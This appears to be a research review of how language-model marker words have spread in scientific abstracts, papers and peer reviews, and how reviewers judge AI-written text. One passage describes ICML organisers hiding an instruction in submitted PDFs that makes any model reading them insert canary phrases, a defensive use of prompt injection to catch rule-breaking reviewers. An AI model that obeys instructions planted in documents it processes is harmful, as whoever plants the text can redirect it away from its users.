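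Finally, they compared the actual frequency, p, with the projected one, q, using both the gap (p − q) and the ratio (p/q). Counts from another study show how the two measures differ. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched for 80 suspected marker words in 1.25 million full papers from the publisher MDPI. "Enhance" appeared in 28.1% of the papers from 2021 and 29.2% of those from 2022. At that rate of growth it would have reached 31.4% in 2024, but it reached 52.1%, a gap of 20.7 points and a ratio of 1.7. "Delve" appeared in 0.5% of papers in both 2021 and 2022, so its projection for 2024 was also 0.5%. It reached 4.9%, a gap of only 4.4 points but a ratio of about 10.

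In Kobak's study of biomedical abstracts, "delves" was 28 times as frequent in 2024 as projected, and "underscores" almost 14 times. This ratio is best for finding rare words, so common words are easier to find by the gap between actual and projected frequency, which was 5.2 percentage points for "potential" and 3.7 for "crucial".

### Nouns in the Covid years, verbs in 2024

Medical vocabulary has changed suddenly before. "Ebola" had a ratio of 9.9 in 2015 and "Zika" one of 40.4 in 2017. But these words were fairly rare, and no word had a gap above one point in any year from 2013 to 2019. The pandemic then produced gaps of up to six points. Kobak and colleagues counted 190 excess words (those whose gap or ratio passed a set threshold) in 2021 and 454 in 2024. Both counts treat "delve" and "delves" as separate words.

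They sorted all 900 excess words since 2013 into content words and style words, without looking at each word's year. Almost all the excess words of the Covid years were content words, such as "remdesivir". Of all the content words, 79% were nouns. In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words. Two thirds of those were verbs and another 14% were adjectives.

This is what one would expect if language models caused the second wave. An epidemic gives scientists new things to write about, and the names of those things are nouns. A model that rewords an abstract should leave the drug, the patients and the results as they were. It mostly changes the words around them, for example by replacing "show" with "underscore".

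### From excess words to a lower bound

If the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and nothing else explains the increase, then models helped to write at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share must be higher, because models also reword abstracts without adding "potential".

To catch more of these, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. Adding words to the set stops helping once nearly every human abstract contains one of them, because that leaves almost no room for an excess. They therefore made two sets. The first had 291 style words, each found in fewer than 2% of abstracts, and its gap was 13.6 points. The second had ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", and its gap was 13.4 points. They averaged the two gaps to estimate that language models helped with at least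 13.5% of abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 of the roughly 1.5 million papers PubMed adds each year. For comparison, four words that nearly every Covid paper would contain had a joint gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

Holzwarth and colleagues, a team that includes Kobak, later raised the lower bound with some algebra. Suppose a share β of abstracts had AI help. A word appears in a share L of those abstracts and a share H of the others. Its overall frequency is then:

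p = (1 − β)H + βL

Solving for β gives:

β = (p − H)/(L − H)

H comes from the projection. L is unknown but can't be more than 1, so setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with a projected 33%. The simple gap is 17 percentage points, but the new lower bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

With a large enough set of words, nearly every AI-assisted abstract contains at least one of them, so L is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues used this approach to estimate 68% for abstracts from December 2025. For all of 2024, their method gives 31%, more than twice the earlier 13.5%, although the two collections of papers are not identical. Much of the apparent growth between the two studies is therefore due to the change of method.

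### Counts for 2025 and 2026

Saad and Ting (2026) made the newest estimate for a whole field, astronomy. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, they counted 38 marker words in 207,111 papers and adjusted for each paper's length. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports frequency gaps like those Kobak used, for abstracts in that field. Siler (2026) studied four large publishers and compared how often marker words occurred per thousand words before and after ChatGPT.

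| Field | Text | 2024 | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) |
| Biomedicine (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
| Astronomy (Saad and Ting) | Full papers | 20% | 54% | 87% (first half of 2026) |
| Civil and environmental engineering | Abstracts | 15% | 27% | – |
| Several fields, four publishers (Siler) | Full papers | 36% | 57% | – |

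The engineers' figures look low mainly because they are simple gaps. The comparable figure for biomedicine in 2024 is 13.5%, slightly below theirs. Differences within engineering are easier to interpret because the method is the same throughout. In 2025, the estimate was 34.6% for construction journals and 12.9% for geotechnical journals.

Rankings of fields go out of date quickly. United Nations University's *Adoption and Detection Overview* put computer science first in September 2024, with 22.5% of abstracts, compared with 10.3% in biomedicine and 9.8% in physics. The newer studies find much higher percentages than any of these in biomedicine and astronomy a year later.

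The 54% estimate for astronomy in 2025 depends on an assumption about how common the marker words would be today without AI. Saad and Ting tried three such assumptions, which gave estimates from 54% to about 80%, and no other variation they tested lowered the figure below 36%. A doubling in marker words could mean that every paper uses them twice as often or that a quarter of papers use them five times as often. To distinguish between such possibilities, Saad and Ting examined 392 papers that declared AI use, which contained marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the earlier rate. If authors who don't disclose AI use also remove more of the marker words, the true share is higher than the estimate.

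Saad and Ting also found a problem with Holzwarth's method. They applied it to ten words that AI use should not make more common, such as "galaxy" and "redshift". The method should have detected no AI use, but its result for 2025 was 51%. It only checks whether a word appears anywhere in a paper, and the typical astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, so every word became more likely to appear at least once.

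The 89% figure for full biomedical papers may be too high for the same reason. But Holzwarth and colleagues also analysed random 255-word passages, so that the length of the paper couldn't affect the result. In December 2025 they estimated that 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections had AI help. Since AI help in the discussion is enough for a paper to count as AI-assisted, 68% is a reasonable minimum for whole papers.

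The estimates also differ greatly between countries. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of 2025 papers from South Korea had AI help, compared with 28% from the United Kingdom. Authors who aren't native English speakers have more reason to use a model. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use models just as often and be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words, which would hide their use from any word count.

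### Why "delve" fell while "underscore" kept rising

Of the 80 marker words that Thelwall and Kousha tracked, 30 became less common in 2025. The table gives the percentage of MDPI papers that contain each word.

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| intricate | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| crucial | 29.8 | 30.0 | 41.7 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
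| underscore | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 21.0 |
| robust | 16.7 | 16.0 | 19.3 | 28.6 | 41.8 |
| paradigm | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| synergy | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

"Delve" fell to less than half of its 2024 share, though it was still about four times as common as before ChatGPT. In astronomy, Saad and Ting found that "delve" also declined after mid-2024, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026.

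One explanation is that authors delete words they know look suspicious. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, examined 1.3 million abstracts on arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before publication. "Intricate", "realm" and other well-known markers began to decline there in April 2024. In March and April, several papers had named such words as typical of ChatGPT, in both peer reviews and papers. "Significant" kept rising, although one of those papers had named it too. Fewer people had cited that paper, and the word is too ordinary to arouse much suspicion.

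Other researchers had attributed the decline to a new model, GPT-4o. Geng and Trotta answer that GPT-4o came out in May, after the decline had begun. This is a good argument that GPT-4o didn't cause the first drop, but it doesn't rule out earlier updates to other models.

The theory that authors delete known AI markers explains "underscore" less well. Kobak and colleagues listed "underscores" right after "delves" among their rare markers, yet the share of MDPI papers containing "underscore" nearly doubled in 2025. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), Kousha and Thelwall suggest that the word survives because it is more acceptable in academic writing than "delve" or "showcase". Authors may therefore leave it in even when they notice it.

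Deletion also can't explain why some words became more common late. Use of "paradigm" barely changed between 2021 and 2024, while use of "crucial" doubled. "Paradigm" then rose from 5.9% to 10.1% in a single year, and "synergy" followed a similar pattern. If the models of 2023 had tended to use these words, both should have risen along with "crucial". A new research fashion could explain one such word, but newer models with a different vocabulary are a more likely explanation for the group. *Beyond Via* (2026) similarly reports that some models tend to use "via" in titles, and that the word has become more common in the titles of real papers since 2025.

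A third possibility is that people have picked up the words from reading AI-written prose and now use them without AI help. This could explain part of the rise, though not a decline, and the estimates of AI use would then be too high. Kobak and colleagues expect the effect to be small and slow. Authors who avoid "delve" in their own writing lower the estimates, and Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger.

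Authors probably caused the first drop, given its timing and how well known the words were. Newer models probably explain much of the change since.

### Why models overuse these words

Language models use some words more often than people do, even though they learn by predicting human-written text. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for the reasons. They identified 21 words that had spread through PubMed abstracts without an obvious cause, such as a new disease, and that ChatGPT also overused when it wrote abstracts from summaries of older ones. The training data probably isn't the reason, because ChatGPT used these words far more often than they appear in Wikipedia articles, news texts or earlier abstracts. Juzek and Ward also found no regional variety of English in which the words were especially common, although others had suggested that they came from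 one, such as Nigerian English.

They think the most likely cause is learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. People compare two answers from a model and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. If these raters slightly prefer answers that contain "underscore", the model learns to use the word more.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward tested this in two ways. They first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before this stage of training and one from after it, by having both continue the same 9,853 abstracts from 2020. The earlier version used "underscore" as a verb about 4 times per million words, and the later one used it 125 times. Earlier studies had named 32 words as typical of AI, and the later version used 28 of them more often.

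Juzek and Ward then imitated the feedback stage. They recruited 400 people, most of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Each person chose between two AI-written abstracts of the same study, one with many of the overused words and one with few. Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

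Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent. They also fitted a model that allows for differences among raters and among abstracts. Its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily be chance. The very small p-value they report for this model comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. Raters also tended to reject abstracts that contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase between the two versions of Llama, perhaps because they had already learned to associate it with AI.

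A preference of two or three points could matter, because training can amplify a small bias over many comparisons. The comparison of the two Llama versions is stronger evidence, but the versions differ in more than human feedback. For example, the later one had also learned to follow instructions. Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that this causes overuse, but their experiment can't rule it out. The evidence that overuse comes from the later stages of training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it comes from the raters' choices.

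### What a marker word reveals about a single paper

Kobak and colleagues stress that their method can't identify individual AI-written abstracts. A made-up marker word helps to explain why. Suppose it appears in 3% of AI-written abstracts and 0.1% of human ones, and that 10% of all abstracts are AI-written. In a pool of 100,000 abstracts, the numbers would be:

| | With the marker | Without it | Total |
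|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Human-written | 90 | 89,910 | 90,000 |

Of the 390 abstracts with the marker word, 300 are AI-written, so finding the word raises the probability of AI authorship from 10% to 77%. Humans wrote nearly a quarter of the abstracts with the word, and 97% of the AI-written abstracts don't contain it. If the word is missing, the probability falls only from 10% to 9.7%. In an experiment where half the abstracts are AI-written, someone who answered "AI" when the word appeared and "human" otherwise would be right 51.5% of the time.

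A longer list of words works better. If 20 such markers occurred independently, 46% of AI-written abstracts would contain at least one, compared with 2% of human ones. But Kousha and Thelwall found that papers with "underscore" often contain other markers too, so each additional word catches fewer new papers than this calculation suggests.

Common markers have the opposite weakness, since they occur in many AI-assisted abstracts but also in many human ones. The share of biomedical abstracts containing "these" rose by 17 percentage points, but the word is weak evidence about any single abstract. If 68% of biomedical abstracts had AI help in December 2025, the figures for "these" imply that it appeared in 58% of them and in 33% of the rest. Finding "these" in an abstract would then raise the probability of AI help from 68% to 79%, and not finding it would lower the probability to 57%.

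Some real words are much stronger evidence of model use. "Underscore" appeared in 0.8% of MDPI papers in 2021 and 21.0% in 2025. If language models caused the entire increase, then 96% of the 2025 papers with the word contain it because of a model, though the model may have polished only one paragraph. The 96% is also an average over all authors, so it doesn't apply to a scientist who already used "underscore" in every paper before 2022.

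Marker words are becoming weaker evidence as well. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted astronomy papers used these words at 3.5 times the ordinary rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026. The invented word was 30 times as common in AI abstracts as in human ones. If it were only 3.5 times as common, finding it would raise the probability that an abstract was AI-written from 10% to 28%. If it were 1.5 times as common, the probability would rise only to 14%.

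## How has the wording of peer reviews changed, and can anyone tell?

Marker words spread through peer reviews as well as papers. In the reviews for ICLR 2024, the conference's first after ChatGPT's release, a sentence was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) used adjectives like these to make the first estimate of AI use in reviews. They concluded that a model had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences.

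### Reviews as a mixture

Their method treats the sentences in a conference's reviews as a mixture, with a share α from a language model and the rest from people:

(1 − α)P + αQ

P describes how often each adjective appears in human sentences, which Liang and colleagues measured in ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022. Q describes the same for AI sentences, which they measured in reviews they had a model write. As an invented example, suppose "commendable" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 3.1% of AI sentences and 0.4% of sentences in a new set of reviews. Then α is (0.4 − 0.1)/(3.1 − 0.1), or 10%. Holzwarth and colleagues later used the same formula for abstracts, but Liang and colleagues measured the frequency in AI text directly. Each adjective would give a slightly different α, so they chose the one that makes the whole collection of sentences most probable.

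When they tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text, its estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. These are the results for real reviews:

| Conference | Last reviews before ChatGPT | First reviews after |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR (machine learning) | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL (robot learning) | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP (language processing) | – | 16.9% |

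The figures in the middle column should be close to zero, so they show roughly how much the method overestimates. The increase at ICLR was therefore about nine points. The highest estimate, for EMNLP, has no earlier figure to compare it with.

The estimates hardly rose when ChatGPT only corrected the spelling and grammar of human reviews. But when it expanded a short outline of a human review into full paragraphs, the method counted nearly all of the result as AI text. A reviewer who gave ChatGPT a list of objections therefore counts the same as one who gave it only the paper. Liang and colleagues don't believe many reviewers left the whole job to ChatGPT at the time.

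They found no increase in reviews for 15 Nature group journals, but that result is probably out of date. The commercial blog Manusights mentions a 2026 study that put AI-generated text at about 12% of *Nature Communications* reviews from 2025.

### The 21% estimate

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reports that, by the same method, about 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025 contained more than 15% AI text, almost double the share of the year before. The best-known figure comes from the following year's conference. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University and other researchers had received unusually wordy reviews that asked for non-standard statistical analyses. Neubig offered a reward to anyone who would scan all the reviews, and Pangram Labs, which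 sells detection software, responded the next day.

Emi (2025) reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that Pangram's EditLens detector classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, Emi ran EditLens on all the ICLR reviews from 2022. It labelled none fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 lightly edited.

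Pangram benefits commercially from a high number, but false alarms on purely human reviews can't explain 21%. AI-edited reviews are a bigger problem. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, Pangram caught 98.3% of fully generated reviews but also labelled 3.1% of merely polished ones as AI. We can use those rates to work out how far polishing could have inflated the estimate. If g is the true share of generated reviews and a model had polished every other review, then:

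0.983g + 0.031(1 − g) = 0.21

This gives g = 19%, so polishing alone would change the estimate very little. Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes are harder to correct for. Saha and colleagues found that detectors sometimes label these as fully AI-generated, and they warn that the 21% probably includes some of them. The 21% is a safer estimate of how many reviews were worded mostly by a model than of how many reviewers had no opinion of their own.

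Newer software is designed to separate these two groups. Li, Duarte and Li (2026), in *PeerReveal*, compare the claims in a review with those in AI-generated reviews of the same paper, on the theory that a reviewer who contributed some judgment will make different points. They tested their detector on 5,430 reviews from machine learning, the life sciences and the social sciences. Training it on deliberately difficult examples raised its macro-F1 from 70.5% to 82.4%. This score falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector gets 100%. The improvement is large, but the detector still makes far too many errors to justify accusing individual reviewers.

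### More summary, less about originality

AI assistance seems to change what reviews cover as well as how they are worded. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues used software to label the sentences of 188,198 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews by what they evaluated. After language models appeared, reviews became longer and more fluent, with more summary and more comments on surface clarity, but less about originality and whether others could replicate the work. These differences were larger between AI-assisted reviews and the rest than between reviews written before and after language models appeared.

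Wu and colleagues identified the AI-assisted reviews with Liang's method, which works best on large collections, so they probably misclassified some. Random mistakes would make the differences look smaller than they are. It's less clear whether AI caused the differences. Reviewers who know little about a topic may write more summary anyway, and may also be more likely to ask a model for help. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in reviews by reviewers who reported low confidence, and in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline.

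Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model can summarise a paper from its text alone, while judging originality takes knowledge of other work. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) compared 16 human and 16 GPT-4o reviews of five papers and found that none of the GPT-4o reviews referred to a specific earlier work. Liang and colleagues similarly estimated less AI text in the real conference reviews that contained "et al.", which usually means that the reviewer cited something.

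However, a lack of references may no longer be a good sign that AI wrote a review. The AI conference AAAI officially added an AI review to the human ones in its 2026 round, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) explains that the system that wrote the AI reviews could search the web.

Current models and human reviewers also emphasise different weaknesses. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) had three models review 300 ICLR submissions. The models complained more often than human reviewers about missing comparisons with baselines (existing methods that a new one should beat), and less often about computing costs. But both groups frequently criticised the experiments, the theory and the clarity of the writing, so it is hard to tell from a single complaint whether a model or a person made it.

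### Slightly higher scores

AI-assisted reviews give papers somewhat better scores. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the detector GPTZero on 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8% had AI help. They then compared reviews of the same paper, so that differences in quality between papers could not affect the result. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. When an AI-assisted review and a human one gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

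To see whether this affected decisions, Russo Latona and colleagues matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched with one whose human reviewers gave it 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline pairs, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

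Russo Latona and colleagues interpret these as effects of AI assistance, but their comparisons control for the paper and not for the reviewer. If unsure reviewers avoid harsh scores and also use ChatGPT more, the same gap would appear even if ChatGPT didn't influence anyone's opinion. Emi also found higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement, and concludes that reviewers are letting AI judge the papers for them. He argues that scores would otherwise be the same with and without AI, which again assumes that reviewers who use AI are similar to those who don't.

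The gap of only 0.14 points suggests that most reviewers in 2024 chose their own scores. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had models review 60 ICLR 2026 papers without any human input. The average score was 7.3 from GPT-5.1, 6.1 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.3 from the human reviewers. If reviewers in 2024 had copied scores that inflated from a model, the gap would have been much larger, although the models of the time may have given lower scores.

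### Do authors and editors recognise AI reviews?

There seem to be no published experiments testing whether authors, fellow reviewers or area chairs (the senior reviewers who recommend which papers to accept) can pick out AI-written reviews. The closest is a test by Wang and colleagues of one trained undergraduate, who was almost always right about peer reviews but only had to choose between two texts.

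*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study at a cardiology journal, came close to testing whether editors can recognize AI-written reviews. The researchers collected 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts and generated 41 more with AI. Two colleagues who knew the source of each review rewrote all 118 in one format, removing bullet points, formulaic openings and other features typical of AI. Two experienced editors then scored the reviews without knowing which were AI-written. On average, they gave the AI reviews 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4.

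Zancanaro and colleagues did not ask the editors to guess who wrote each review, but they acknowledge that the editors might have recognised some of the AI reviews anyway. Any recommendations the editors saw could have helped them do so, because every AI review recommended major revision or rejection, while 11 of the 77 human reviews recommended something else.

The best evidence on whether authors can recognize AI-written reviews comes from their complaints. Baumann and colleagues searched all 159,775 author comments on ICLR 2026 submissions and found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular reviewer of using AI to write the review. Pangram had classified 50 of those 58 reviews (86%) as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. If authors had accused reviewers at random, Pangram would have classified only about 12 of the 58 as fully AI-generated.

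This doesn't mean that authors recognise most AI reviews:

| Pangram's label | Reviews | Accused by authors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 15,899 | 50 | 1 in 318 |
| Human or AI-assisted | 59,901 | 8 | 1 in 7,488 |

Treating the two rates as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d-prime of about 0.9, well below that of the best panels. Authors with only moderate skill can be right in most of their accusations if they complain only about the most blatant cases. But this figure is doubtful, because authors may notice an AI-written review without saying so. Few would want to offend a reviewer who is about to decide their score. The conference also asked authors to report bad reviews in confidential messages, which Baumann and colleagues may not have searched.

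A complaint independently confirms Pangram's label only if the author who complained hadn't seen the label. Pangram put its results for the whole conference online on 18 November 2025, so anyone who complained later could have looked up the review's label first. Baumann and colleagues still present the complaints as independent confirmation.

When Pangram's results supported the authors' accusations, the authors had often cited concrete evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist. One reviewer admitted using ChatGPT. In the eight cases where Pangram's results contradicted the accusations, the authors had only vague suspicions. So the supported accusations may have depended more on checking facts than on recognising prose. In an article for Stuff, a researcher describes comparing a suspicious review with the output of AI models and finding striking similarities, but no definitive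 proof.

Emi lists signs that authors can look for, including short bold labels followed by a colon, minor objections and many words with little content, but gives no error rates for them. Length is a weak sign. The fully AI-generated reviews averaged 507 words and the others 424, but Baumann and colleagues' statistics imply a standard deviation of roughly 230 words. If half the reviews were fully AI-generated, a reader who judged by length alone would be right about 57% of the time.

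Stock phrases are even less useful in practice. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 13 of the 60 papers. In a sample of 2,000 real ICLR reviews that Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated, no phrase of six or more words appeared in more than 0.8% of reviews. Real reviewers use different models and prompts, so a phrase that identifies one reviewer's AI text may be missing from other reviewers' AI text.

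Area chairs read several reviews of each paper, so they might notice an AI one more easily. Baumann and colleagues tested how well review scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 ICLR papers that had both human and AI reviews. A random accepted paper had a higher average human score than a random rejected paper about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. Area chairs may have recognised the AI reviews and given them less weight.

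Much of the gap arises because papers had about four reviews each, usually more of them human than AI, and an average of three scores is more reliable than a single score. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. The remaining gap could mean that area chairs discounted AI reviews, or just that AI scores contain less information about the paper.

### What conferences did instead

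Conferences have mostly avoided relying on anyone's ability to recognise AI prose. ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to find papers and reviews worth checking. An area chair then had to look for concrete problems, such as false claims or invented references, and reviewers responsible for them could have their own papers rejected. A human-written review with the same faults would break the same rules, so the conference didn't have to prove that AI had written a review.

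ICML, another large machine-learning conference, did try to prove AI use in 2026, without judging anyone's style. Each reviewer worked under a policy that either banned language models entirely or allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred the policy allowing models had to work under the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the organisers hid an instruction in each submitted PDF, telling any model that read it to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by accident.

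The organisers found 795 violations by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every case, and the organisers estimated a 0.0001 chance of wrongly flagging even one review. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, compared with Pangram's 21% at ICLR, but the two figures measure different things. ICML counted violations only among reviewers under the stricter policy, so their rate must have been higher than 1%. Agarwal and colleagues also say the method may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone gives the PDF to a model and pastes the answer into the review form.

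## Do reviewers rate a text differently when they believe AI wrote it?

Reviewers tend to favour texts they believe are human-written, especially when they pick a winner or decide what to publish. It is harder to show that suspecting AI lowers their opinion of a text, because disliking a text may itself lead them to suspect AI. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar and colleagues disclosed each abstract's authorship to machine-learning researchers. Average ratings rose for every kind of abstract, but least for AI-generated ones.

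### Ratings when the source is hidden

The journal *Stroke* ran an essay contest in 2024 with 22 essays by people and 12 by four language models. *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content*, by Silva, Khera and colleagues, reports that the 38 editorial board members who scored the essays gave the two groups mostly similar ratings, but rated the AI essays higher for composition. They identified the type of author correctly only 50% of the time. Because they guessed so poorly, a prejudice against AI would have lowered the scores of many human essays too, so it could not have pushed the two groups' averages far apart.

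AI text had a larger advantage in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing*, where three experienced reviewers scored 69 medical abstracts from 0 to 2. For clarity, coherence, structure and language, the median score was 2 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek and 1 for the human authors. Cliff's delta for clarity was 0.83 between ChatGPT and the human authors. This is the share of all possible pairs of AI and human scores in which the AI score is higher, minus the share in which the human score is higher. A delta of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that the AI score is always higher.

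But the models had seen only the papers' titles, so they could invent results that made for a tidy abstract, while the human authors had to report what they had found. The reviewers checked the accuracy of the human abstracts against the published articles but could judge the AI abstracts only on plausibility, so the equal accuracy scores mean little. The reported tie between ChatGPT and the human authors on conciseness, with a delta of 0.066, looks like an error, because the medians and quartiles in the same paper imply a delta above 0.1.

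Reviewers in a mock conference accepted revised abstracts at similar rates whether a human or AI had written the first draft. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write new abstracts for 45 computer-science papers from 2024, using excerpts from each paper. They paid 297 people with a background in computer science to revise either the published abstracts or the AI ones, with a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. The 159 reviewers, most of them graduate students, saw each revised abstract beside the published one and scored how well it represented the research. Three reviewers voted on each abstract without knowing who had written the first draft.

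When the revisers didn't know the source either, reviewers accepted 73.0% of the human abstracts and 70.6% of the AI ones. With about 225 abstracts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 11 points in favour of the human abstracts to 6 points in favour of the AI ones, so a moderate penalty against the AI abstracts is still possible.

The scoring may also have put the human abstracts at a disadvantage. Reviewers accepted an abstract by scoring it above 50, and 50 meant it was exactly as good as the published one. If a reviser had barely changed a human abstract, it was nearly identical to the published one, so a fair reviewer would have scored it about 50 and rejected it. The revisers' own ratings avoid this problem. Revisers who didn't know the source rated the AI abstracts 73 out of 100 for readability and the human ones 68.

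In *The great AI witch hunt*, Hadan and colleagues gave each of 17 reviewers two published abstracts in three versions: the original, a paraphrase by Google's Gemini, and a version that Gemini generated from the paraphrase and parts of the paper. The versions did not differ significantly in their ratings for accuracy, reliability, honesty, clarity or how compelling they were. However, the researchers had chosen the number of reviewers to detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

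Under blind conditions, expert readers have mostly rated AI-written prose about as highly as human prose, and often higher for style. There are exceptions. GPT-5.5's abstracts got the lowest quality ratings in the urology study by Hack and colleagues, and Cheng's experts much preferred the original abstracts to those from a tool built on GPT-3.5. But if expert readers rate texts lower when they believe AI wrote them, poor writing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

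### Ratings sorted by what readers believed

In the experiment by Ozkara and colleagues, radiology editors scored GPT-4's editorials slightly higher than human ones on most measures. But editorials the editors believed were human-written scored higher in most categories than those they believed were AI-written, regardless of who had actually written them.

The preference was stronger in the pair task, where the editors had to say which of two editorials was AI-written and which one a journal should publish. They chose the one they took for human 82% of the time. Since they had identified the human editorial in 70% of pairs, one can estimate how often they chose the one that a person had really written. If the preference was equally strong whether or not the editor had guessed right, the share is:

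0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.18 = 63%

So the editors probably chose the human editorial in most pairs, although they had scored the AI ones slightly higher when judging them singly. But a decision to publish depends on more than quality. An editor may think that a journal shouldn't print an AI-written editorial however good it is, and having to identify the AI text in the same task makes that objection hard to ignore.

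In the *Stroke* contest, Silva and colleagues similarly found that reviewers were biased against naming an essay the best on its topic if they judged it to be AI-generated. Here too, a reviewer might admire an essay but not want to give AI writing a prize.

### Disliking a text and then calling it AI

Both findings compare texts that readers judged to be AI-written with texts they judged to be human-written. If readers expect AI prose to be dull or clumsy, they will attribute dull or clumsy texts to AI, and those texts will get low scores even if nobody is prejudiced against AI. In that case, the low opinion causes the belief that AI wrote the text, which is an example of reverse causation.

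In a hypothetical example, a reader scores 100 texts purely on their merits, giving half of them 2 points and the other half 4. The reader then guesses who wrote them, calling 70% of the low-scoring texts AI but only 30% of the high-scoring ones. The texts called AI average 2.6 points and the others 3.4, a gap of 0.8 points.

| Reader's guess | Texts that scored 2 | Texts that scored 4 | Average score |
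|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 35 | 15 | 2.6 |
| Human | 15 | 35 | 3.4 |

The texts that the reader guessed were AI-written score 0.8 points lower on average, although the guesses did not affect any score. The numbers in the table don't depend on who wrote the texts, so the gap would be the same if all 100 authors were human.

In Hadan's study, reviewers may have guessed who wrote a text from how good it seemed. They rated AI involvement in each text from 0 to 10, and the averages were 5.1 for the generated versions, 4.4 for the human originals and 2.7 for the AI paraphrases. In one of the statistical models, they also found the paraphrases more honest than the originals. If they associated clear, honest writing with people, they would have taken a good paraphrase for human writing even if their beliefs about authorship didn't bias their ratings.

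The *Stroke* results are harder to explain in this way. After adjusting for author attributes and essay quality, Silva and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to call an essay AI-written if it was more persuasive. The odds ratio was 1.53, which would raise a 50% chance of being called AI-written to about 60%. If reviewers had called essays AI-written because they disliked them, they should have suspected persuasive essays less. Apparently, they suspected AI in some essays that had convinced them, then hesitated to name suspected AI essays the best. This makes a real reluctance to favor AI writing more likely, though a reviewer can also find an essay persuasive and dislike it for other reasons.

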